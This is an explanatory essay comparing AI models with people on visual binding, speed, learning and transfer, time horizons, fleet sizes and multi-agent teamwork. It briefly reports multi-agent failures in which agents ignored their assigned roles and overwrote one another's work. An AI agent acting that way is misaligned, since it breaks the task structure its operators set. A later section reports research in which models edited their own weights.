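Models that accept images as well as text have had a difficulty that looks more like a human one, which psychologists call the binding problem. To describe a picture of a green square and a red circle, a viewer has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. People do this by looking at the objects one at a time, and when they have to hurry, they sometimes report a red square that wasn't there.

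In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and three other leading models of the time with a standard visual search task. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model found it, no matter how many red circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, no single feature distinguished it from all the other objects. Accuracy was then about 90% with five objects and dropped well below that as the number rose towards 50.

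The models' accuracy depended on how similar the objects were as well as how many there were. In a counting task, the models did well up to about five objects and then declined sharply, but they did better when every object had its own colour and shape. In a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the shared features can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Models made more errors when scenes contained more sets of objects that could be confused in this way. Cross talk predicts this pattern because similar items interfere with each other, as the old and new values of a billing record do in a model's working memory.

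Newer models do far better on displays of moderate size. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked six model configurations whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no written reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
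| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

To compare the model with people, Wick used data that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2010 on people searching for a red vertical bar among other bars. These people were also right about 98% of the time, but they took longer as the display grew. Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of that time. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each additional letter when the target was present, and hardly any more when colour alone identified the target. People's reaction times show the same contrast.

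People spend longer per item when there is no target, because they have to check more of the display, whereas GPT-5.5 used more tokens per item when there was one. Wick treats this reversal as a lasting difference between models and people. But when all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 showed the human pattern, using 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. The reversal may therefore depend on the display.

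Claude Opus 4.8's results make it harder to argue that a model has to search in steps. It got every trial right on the all-black displays, using three or four tokens per trial regardless of display size. Either its network can compare 32 letters in one or two passes, or it searches in some way that doesn't show in its text output. The counting test in the same study, on which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 97% and 99%, is less informative because its displays held only one to four targets, and the earlier models had failed with six or more.

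Smaller models still make many errors, especially with crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues showed the same images, with up to 256 objects each, to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models from 2025. The models had to answer without reasoning. Mostly the same conditions were hard for people and models, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. In the hardest mixtures, the models were wrong 40% to 50% of the time, which is close to guessing.

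However, the models' errors were unlike human ones. People took longer to be sure that a target was missing, but they were usually right. The models tended to default to one answer. When the target differed from the other objects only in lacking a surface texture, the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but at the largest size they missed about half of the targets that were present. The correlation may therefore reflect the difficulty of the pictures more than a shared way of searching.

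Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside small open models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the internal codes for a green T and a green L overlapped because the model reused its code for "green" in both. During a search, the model attended mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had found that such models tell objects apart with a kind of position-based index, and traced binding errors to failures of that index.

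Haputhanthri and colleagues eliminated the binding errors by training models to write the coordinates of each object, one after another, before answering. This also helped the models with kinds of scenes they had not trained on. In Molmo, a model that already had this training, attention settled on one object at a time as the coordinates appeared. These attention patterns directed the search. When the researchers replaced the pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between.

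In these small models, the limit nearly qualifies as "shared." The symptom resembles the human one, overlapping codes are a leading explanation in both cases, and looking at one object at a time helps both. Haputhanthri and colleagues cite a theory that explains why such different systems would have the same trouble. Reusing one code for "green" lets a system understand a green object it has never seen before, but causes interference when the system handles many objects together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) says that vision models in general are still much worse at binding than the brain. That claim is too broad, because it doesn't hold for the best models of 2026 on displays of 32 letters, though none of these studies tested them on 256 objects.

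### How fast a model reads and writes

Writing one token at a time limits models less than it would if they wrote at human speed. Large hosted models typically produced between 50 and 200 tokens a second in 2025, and in 2024 the chip company Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 2,000. The table converts tokens to words at three-quarters of a word each. The average typing speed, reported by The New York Times, comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers. The reading speeds follow from Zheng and Meister's figures of 28 to 45 bits per second.

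| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 |
| Expert typist | 120 |
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 |
| Person reading English | about 340–540 |
| Model writing 50 tokens a second | 2,250 |
| Model writing 200 tokens a second | 9,000 |
| Model writing 2,000 tokens a second | 90,000 |

Even the slowest of these models writes about 19 times as fast as an expert typist and at least four times as fast as people read. A model writing English at 100 tokens a second would produce about 375 bits per second, by the same calculation that gives the typist 10. Models have a larger advantage in reading because they process input tokens in parallel. A hosted model can usually read a 75,000-word log within about a minute, while a person reading 340 words a minute would need more than three and a half hours.

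Much of a reasoning model's output is reasoning that the user never sees, so useful text can arrive far more slowly than the model generates tokens. If a model generates 100 tokens a second and writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, the answer takes about five minutes. An expert who already knew the answer could type it in less than a minute and a half.

The advantage can reverse on tasks that people do at a glance. In Wolfe and colleagues' search for a red bar, each additional item added about 9 milliseconds to people's search time when the target was present. In Wick's search for a red T, GPT-5.5 used five extra tokens for each letter, which would take 50 milliseconds at 100 tokens a second. The comparison is rough because the displays differed, but the model would have to write more than 500 tokens a second to match the human pace.

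## Do AI systems learn slowly, and does their learning carry over to new tasks?

A language model can read a manual in under a minute and apply it immediately, but in ordinary use it retains nothing from the manual once the text leaves its context window. Training makes a lasting change, but takes thousands of times more text than a child hears. It is harder to establish how far a skill learned in training carries over to different work, for both models and people.

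### Practice and transfer in people

In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked chess players in Argentina about their practice. Players who reached master level needed about 11,000 hours on average. The quickest needed about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, and the slowest needed more than 23,000.

Psychologists use the word "transfer" when a skill learned on one task carries over to another. Transfer is near when the tasks are alike and far when they have little in common. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The participants improved much less on these than on the rectangles they had practised with. Thorndike and Woodworth inferred that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

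Modern reviews mostly find that training people in one skill does little for unrelated abilities. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier reviews of memory training, video games, music lessons and chess. Training helped with similar tasks, but its effect on distant abilities was about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schooling may be an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year raises IQ scores by one to five points, though this could reflect gains in several narrower skills that the tests use.

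The programmer with the billing job can therefore expect her week with an unfamiliar database to help her with the next database, but it probably won't make her a better judge of business plans.

### More text than a childhood

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced two tracks with fixed collections of text, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. Children hear up to about 7 million words a year, so the larger collection has roughly as many words as a child has heard by age 13.

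| Learner | Words of input |
|---|---|
| BabyLM, small track | 10 million |
| BabyLM, large track | 100 million |
| Child by the age of 13 | under 100 million |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 | about 1 trillion |
| Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 | about 11 trillion |

A child would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3.1 processed in training. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also learn by seeing, touching and talking, and they don't know dozens of languages, tax law and Python by age 13. Researchers also can't reproduce a child's input exactly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children exist, so it makes up only about 5% of the challenge's larger training collection. Children's books, educational videos and similar sources bring the share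 suitable for children to about 40%.

Much of the gap in data seems to come from how developers train models and what they want the models to know. On the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winning entries went over their small collection of text many times. A model can't learn tax law by rereading a collection that contains none, so 100 million words may be enough for learning English but far too few for a general assistant.

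Training an AI system still takes less calendar time than a human childhood, because thousands of processors share the work and a person's learning can't be divided that way.

### Learning that ends with the context

In-context learning needs very few examples. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Almost no Kalamang exists online, so the model could hardly have learned it in training.

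The model cannot use Kalamang in the next conversation unless someone supplies the book again. A person who has studied the book forgets some of it but keeps the rest, and can relearn the forgotten parts more easily. Like the model, the billing agent starts its next session without what it worked out about the new database unless someone supplies that information again.

### Why lasting updates are risky

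The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release. In the simplest form of training, each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the new examples

The gradient measures how the error changes as each weight changes. It doesn't account for earlier skills, even though they depend on the same weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with the number one, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums with the number two. Unlike a child learning the same sums, the network quickly forgot the first set as it learned the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

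One way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to protect the weights that matter most to old skills. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the error:

total error = new-task error + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, wᵢ is its value now, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with an F of 100 adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving one with an F of 1 by the same amount, so training mostly changes the weights that matter least to the old task. But each weight the penalty holds in place is less available for the new skill.

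The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that this caused less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it stays closer to its earlier behavior.

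A developer that can retrain carefully and test the result can therefore manage forgetting. The problem is harder for a company that wants its billing agent to learn every evening from the day's work. Each update could damage a skill that nobody thought to check, and the developer's pre-release safety tests would have been run on a slightly different model.

### Patel's case

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this gap the main reason that models can't yet do human-like work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI means artificial general intelligence), Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These were short tasks with text as input and output, so they should have been ideal for language models. Patel rated the models five out of ten at them and still hired people, because people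 improved at the work.

On this view, employees are valuable more for what they learn on the job than for raw intelligence. They "build up context, interrogate their own failures" and make many small improvements that nobody asked for. Patel compares working without this kind of learning to a way of teaching the saxophone in which no student learns to play, however good the teacher's notes become. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher then sends the student away and writes notes for the next one, who has never held a saxophone and must play from them.

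Patel acknowledges that models learn within a session. Their suggestions improve after a user rewrites a few paragraphs, but they lose that understanding when the session ends. Summaries don't fully preserve it because they leave out the reasons behind decisions. For example, Claude Code would undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary didn't explain why they had made it. Patel also considers reinforcement learning, which could teach a model an editor's skills, but someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, whereas his human editors learned by noticing things as they worked.

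The strongest evidence for Patel's position is Kwa and colleagues' finding that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors when working on the maintainers' own code. The contractors were skilled programmers, so most of that difference must come from what the maintainers had learned on the job. If an agent is always a newcomer, it never gains that advantage.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, models would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that even without further progress, companies could automate such work within five years by collecting data on each kind of job. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

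### Can notes and retraining replace it?

The saxophone comparison is unfair to language models in one respect. The next student has never played, but the next instance of a model is already an expert and can read the complete record of the last lesson. If a supervisor writes 2,000 words of corrections every working day for six months, the total is about 240,000 words, or 320,000 tokens. Leading models accept about a million tokens, so the next instance can read the corrections in full instead of a summary.

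An agent doesn't always benefit from having the record of its earlier work in view. When Jin and colleagues gave agents chains of related bugs to fix, keeping the earlier conversation made almost no difference. A human programmer would expect to do better on a third bug in the same code after fixing the first two. Deng and colleagues' agents saved some effort midway through a project by reusing what they had found, but there is little sign that experience made them more skilful.

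Keeping the right text can matter much more when the task is to discover rules. GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments only with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and compacted long conversations. External memory can carry such facts from one job to the next. It is less suited to carrying a supervisor's taste, which the supervisor may be unable to put into words.

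Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can teach a model some things that nobody has written down. In 2025 the company Cursor described retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model learned from whether people accepted or rejected its suggestions, so no one had to explain what made a suggestion annoying. Cursor could release a new version several times a day. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often.

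This is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, so if Patel's claim is that users can teach models only through prompts, it is wrong. But Cursor had hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from, and users quickly accepted or rejected each suggestion. A billing agent at one company might receive five corrections a week, some months after the mistake. Late 2026 systems have weakened Patel's objection most for jobs with abundant feedback or with rules that an agent can write down. The objection still mostly holds for a small team with particular habits.

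### Models that edit their own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported a different way for a model to change itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. The model could run code, read its internal states and compare its edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to decide for itself which weights to change.

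The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that no session had used, each answered eight times. That gain is far too large to attribute to chance. Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, the one with 4 billion made changes that broke it and then withdrew them, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

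The successful edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and afterwards fewer answers ran out of tokens. The original model had once repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. An earlier session had found that most of its answers hit the token limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model seems to have learned to stop, which is useful, but the edit didn't teach it new mathematics.

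Two other papers from the same month support the same conclusion. In *Self-WSP* (2026), self-editing raised a model's score on school word problems from 11.8% to 61.0%. Another edit reached 59.9% by changing only 32 numbers. At 32 bits each, those numbers hold 128 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been there, with something preventing its use. The explanation that came with the 61.0% edit didn't match what its code did, which suggests that the edit was found more through testing than through understanding.

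Improvements that build on one another have been much smaller. Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), each edited model wrote the next edit. Over five generations, a 27-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 76.30% to 77.75% on problems that weren't used to choose the edits.

These experiments show that a model's weights can be improved without a training run, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can learn a job. Fan and colleagues' model had practice problems with known answers, and its test problems came from the same collection. A billing agent would have to store particular facts, such as an odd date format and which customers dispute their invoices, without losing its other skills. It would also have to learn from mistakes that nobody had pointed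 out. A direct test would give an agent a month of work at one company, then compare its performance on new tasks there with that of a fresh instance that had the same notes.

### Does practice on checkable work improve judgment?

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check an answer in seconds. The method is harder to apply to slow or vague work. Patel points out that an agent may have to spend two hours on a computer task before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and a pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information. If skill at checkable work carries over to other work, developers can improve a model's judgment by training it on tasks that are easy to mark. Human evidence on far transfer suggests that it would not carry over, but more tasks may share elements for a network trained on nearly every subject.

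In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether learning carries over to new tasks by training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's results in other areas, whereas training on worked solutions often made them worse. The transfer from reinforcement learning was better than people usually show. But most of the tests in other areas had definite answers, so it's unclear from this study whether the gains extend to tasks without them, such as choosing a research project.

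ARC-AGI-3 has the same gap. Its environments are new to the agent, so a score near 100% is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they saw in training. But its tasks are still easy to check, because the environment responds to every move and the agent finds out when it has succeeded.

Trends across many models suggest that transfer has limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models have to work without external tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work, so this difference is what we would expect if transfer were weak. It also warns that the WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short a period to rule out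 a change.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its most direct comparison of checkable and open-ended work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The paper found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, which is an increase of a little over threefold in a year.

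The update added harder tasks with checkable answers, and public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on them. That is about three and a half working days, somewhat short of the full week reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. None was useful to the staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

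Models are improving even at tasks that require judgment. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", though that bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. The improvement could be transfer from checkable work, but developers may also have trained their models on open-ended tasks or made them larger, and comparing releases can't separate these causes. METR also had only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

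The numbers for checkable work are also uncertain, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure of 27 hours. It could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and the available data couldn't show whether it did.

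A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent more progress in one range than in another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. All the recent growth in horizons has been above that point, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain it.

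### Horizons inside AI companies

AI companies' own work gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measured the company's agents on research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They scored 79% at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Code is usually easy to test, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only source of difficulty.

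A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly that length, a seventh to a fourteenth of METR's 27 hours. Lack of experience with the code could explain a gap of that size. If OpenAI timed its own staff, who know the code, while METR timed newcomers, then by Kwa and colleagues' ratio an outsider would need 10 to 72 hours for the same work. The agents may be about as good as METR found them, but comparable to skilled people who are new to the code rather than to experienced staff. OpenAI could test this by timing skilled outsiders on the same tasks.

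*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the horizon for real work as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, which is more than insiders' experience alone could explain.

Naam considers the objection that some real assignments are impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all assignments. On METR's fitted curve, this shortens the 80% horizon by a further factor of four to six. Together with the effect of unfamiliar code, this could account for the whole gap.

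A fixed share of impossible tasks could not account for slow growth, because it divides every model's horizon by the same amount and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short time, and the work that employees hand to agents may have become harder as the agents improved. If the slower growth continues on a fixed set of tasks, it will be better evidence of weak transfer to real work than the size of the gap.

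## Does running many copies remove the limit of having one body?

Running many copies mostly removes this limit for work done on a computer. A company can run as many instances of a model as its hardware allows, and each starts with everything the model learned in training. But the instances don't share what they learn while working, and large groups of them need coordination. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among a thousand copies is much less reliable than a vote among a thousand independent experts.

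### Why people are hard to copy

While the programmer repairs the billing records, she can't visit a customer or work on a second database. If she leaves, the company has to find someone who has already spent two decades growing up and several more years learning to program. Her notes will help her successor, but they won't contain everything she knows.

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories tried to build a new kind of laser. The design was public, but written sources were not enough, and only teams that had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser succeeded. Teaching in person passes on more than writing does, but it is slow. The student also still has to practise, so a chess master's 11,000 hours of practice do little to reduce the hours the next player needs.

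### What a copy includes

A model's skill is stored in a file. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under seven minutes. Unlike the programmer's notes, the file includes skills that nobody could put into words.

One rack of chips can load a model's weights once and use them for hundreds of conversations at the same time, so running another instance often doesn't require another copy of the weights.

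Copying would also remove much of the risk in hiring. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and that a bad hire is expensive. A company that has tested one instance of a model knows how the next will perform. Patel adds that the best people in a field contribute far more than typical ones, so a model that matched the best could have an explosive effect.

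A new instance still has to catch up with the earlier ones. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each agent started "with no context" and spent significant time finding its bearings. He told the agents to keep detailed progress files for those that came after them.

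A harness can copy an agent's context too. If the billing agent has spent a day learning about the database, the company can start ten instances from its full history, and all ten will have that day's experience. Merging them back into one agent is harder. If the ten work separately and each adds 300,000 tokens, their combined histories come to at least 3 million tokens, about three times what a leading model accepts, so the company would have to discard most of the text or change the weights.

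### How many copies can run at once?

A simple division gives the size of a fleet:

number of agents = tokens per second from all the chips / tokens per second per agent

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the first number for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Several leading models ran at close to that speed in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 producing 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60.

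| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

Inputs 16 times as long cut the number of agents by a factor of 40, mainly because each agent needs more memory. A cache stores the attention keys and values for every token in an agent's context so that the chips don't have to recompute them. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens, so it would take about 4.2 gigabytes at 128,000.

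Each time the chips produce one more token for every agent, they have to read the 500 gigabytes of weights and all of the caches. One read of the weights serves all the agents, but each cache serves only one. The caches hold as much data as the weights once there are about 1,800 agents with short contexts, or 120 with long ones. The computation that attention requires also rises steeply with context length. Agents can therefore share their general skill with little extra hardware, but each agent's memory of its current job takes up hardware that could have run other agents.

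The figure of 14 million could be too low or too high. Epoch AI assumes that for every request, the model reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch before it writes 1,000. A harness that reuses its cache avoids most of that reading, so the chips could support more agents. But Epoch AI also guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the chips would support fewer agents with a larger model.

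An agent may also do more or less work in a day than a person does. At 35 tokens a second, running nonstop, it writes about 3 million tokens a day. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a person's eight-hour workday. Epoch AI's index rates Kimi K2.6 close to GPT-5. If the two models need similar numbers of tokens, one agent does between 0.4 and 4 days of human work per day, and 14 million agents do the work of roughly 5 to 54 million people.

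That range applies only to tasks the model can do. The October estimate was that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. Converting tokens to workers at the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI takes to be 380 words a minute, would give 80 million workers.

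According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. If the first rate applied to the same chips and model, 14 million agents would have become about 65 million by the end of 2026. But customers already use much of that capacity, and Epoch AI's measures of demand were growing about tenfold a year.

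Running more copies doesn't make up for work the model does badly. In the same month, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When a team beats a single agent

A hundred-hour job in which ten hours of work must happen in sequence will take at least ten hours, however many agents share the rest. Dividing the work also takes effort, since the agents have to tell one another what they have done.

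*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) measured both effects with nine models from 2025 or earlier, the strongest including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they reported to a coordinator. In the third, they talked among themselves, and in the fourth, they did both.

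| Type of task | Team's score relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Software repairs | 2% to 15% lower |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 39% to 70% lower |

Financial analysis divides well among several agents because they can research different sides of a question at once, but crafting does not. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens that a single agent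 would have spent on the task.

The researchers gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. The experiment therefore tests whether to split a fixed budget, but a company that adds copies usually pays for more computing too. The losses might be smaller with extra computing, though more tokens wouldn't make the crafting steps easier to separate.

The paper reports that teams of separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. But these factors are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The amplification factor for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

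In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued what goes wrong inside such teams by examining more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven popular frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises their 14 kinds of failure under three headings: flaws in how the developers designed the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, which lists failures such as ignoring an assigned role and repeating finished work. Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the problems. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough without better organisation.

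### Large projects in 2026

In Carlini's compiler project, extra agents helped at one stage but not at the next. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The agents then tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was effectively a single test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the Linux files, leaving a different set for each agent to compile. The agents could then look for different bugs again.

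Carlini's solution depended on having another compiler that already worked. Many jobs have nothing comparable, so someone has to find another way to divide them.

In January 2026, Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser. Fortune (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive to run for long periods. By July, Cursor had redesigned the harness and tested the old and new versions on another task, building the database program SQLite from 835 pages of documentation. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that when both versions used the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace. Most of that activity seems to have been wasted. The old swarm ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, and 1,173 agents worked on its most contested file. It also created three packages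 for the database language SQL, apparently because planners duplicated one another's work.

The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts and passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours. It eventually passed the whole suite with every combination of models Cursor tried. The models were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from how the harness organised them. This supports what Cemri and colleagues said about organisation, though it also suggests that developers can fix many of the failures the researchers found.

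The new harness separates agents that plan from agents that write code. Lin suspects this helps mainly because it keeps each agent's context short, and less because the agents work in parallel. If so, using a team partly compensates for the limits on working memory. The experiment compared two kinds of swarm, so it doesn't show how much either gained over a single agent.

Mathematics suits large teams because a proof divides into smaller statements and a computer can check each one. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used a total of 30,000 agents to translate a 500-page textbook into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. The work took a week and cost about $100,000. One bottleneck was adding finished work to the shared code, which could accept only one change at a time. While a change waited in the queue, the changes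 ahead of it could make it incompatible, and it then had to go back for repairs.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The work succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform that mapped which statements depended on which others, so any agent could look up what to prove next.

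Two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents used ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. They had neither the special platform nor a researcher directing them. The second team was about nine times as fast, but the speedup can't all be attributed to the extra agents, because the team also had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 results from the first proof. Each agent wrote about 19 tokens a second on average. If that is typical, a given set of chips could support nearly twice as many agents as estimated at 35 tokens a second.

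The shared database may explain why such a large team could function. If everyone in a group of n members talks to everyone else, n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to communicate. That is 28 pairs for eight agents and 499,500 for 1,000. With a shared record, each agent only has to check one place. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination used more of them. That optimum is specific to the workflow in the study, and the Fermat project suggests that a different workflow can support far more agents.

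### Copies make the same mistakes

Asking several people and taking the majority answer works well when their errors are independent. If each of three people is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. With eleven such people, the majority is right almost 99% of the time.

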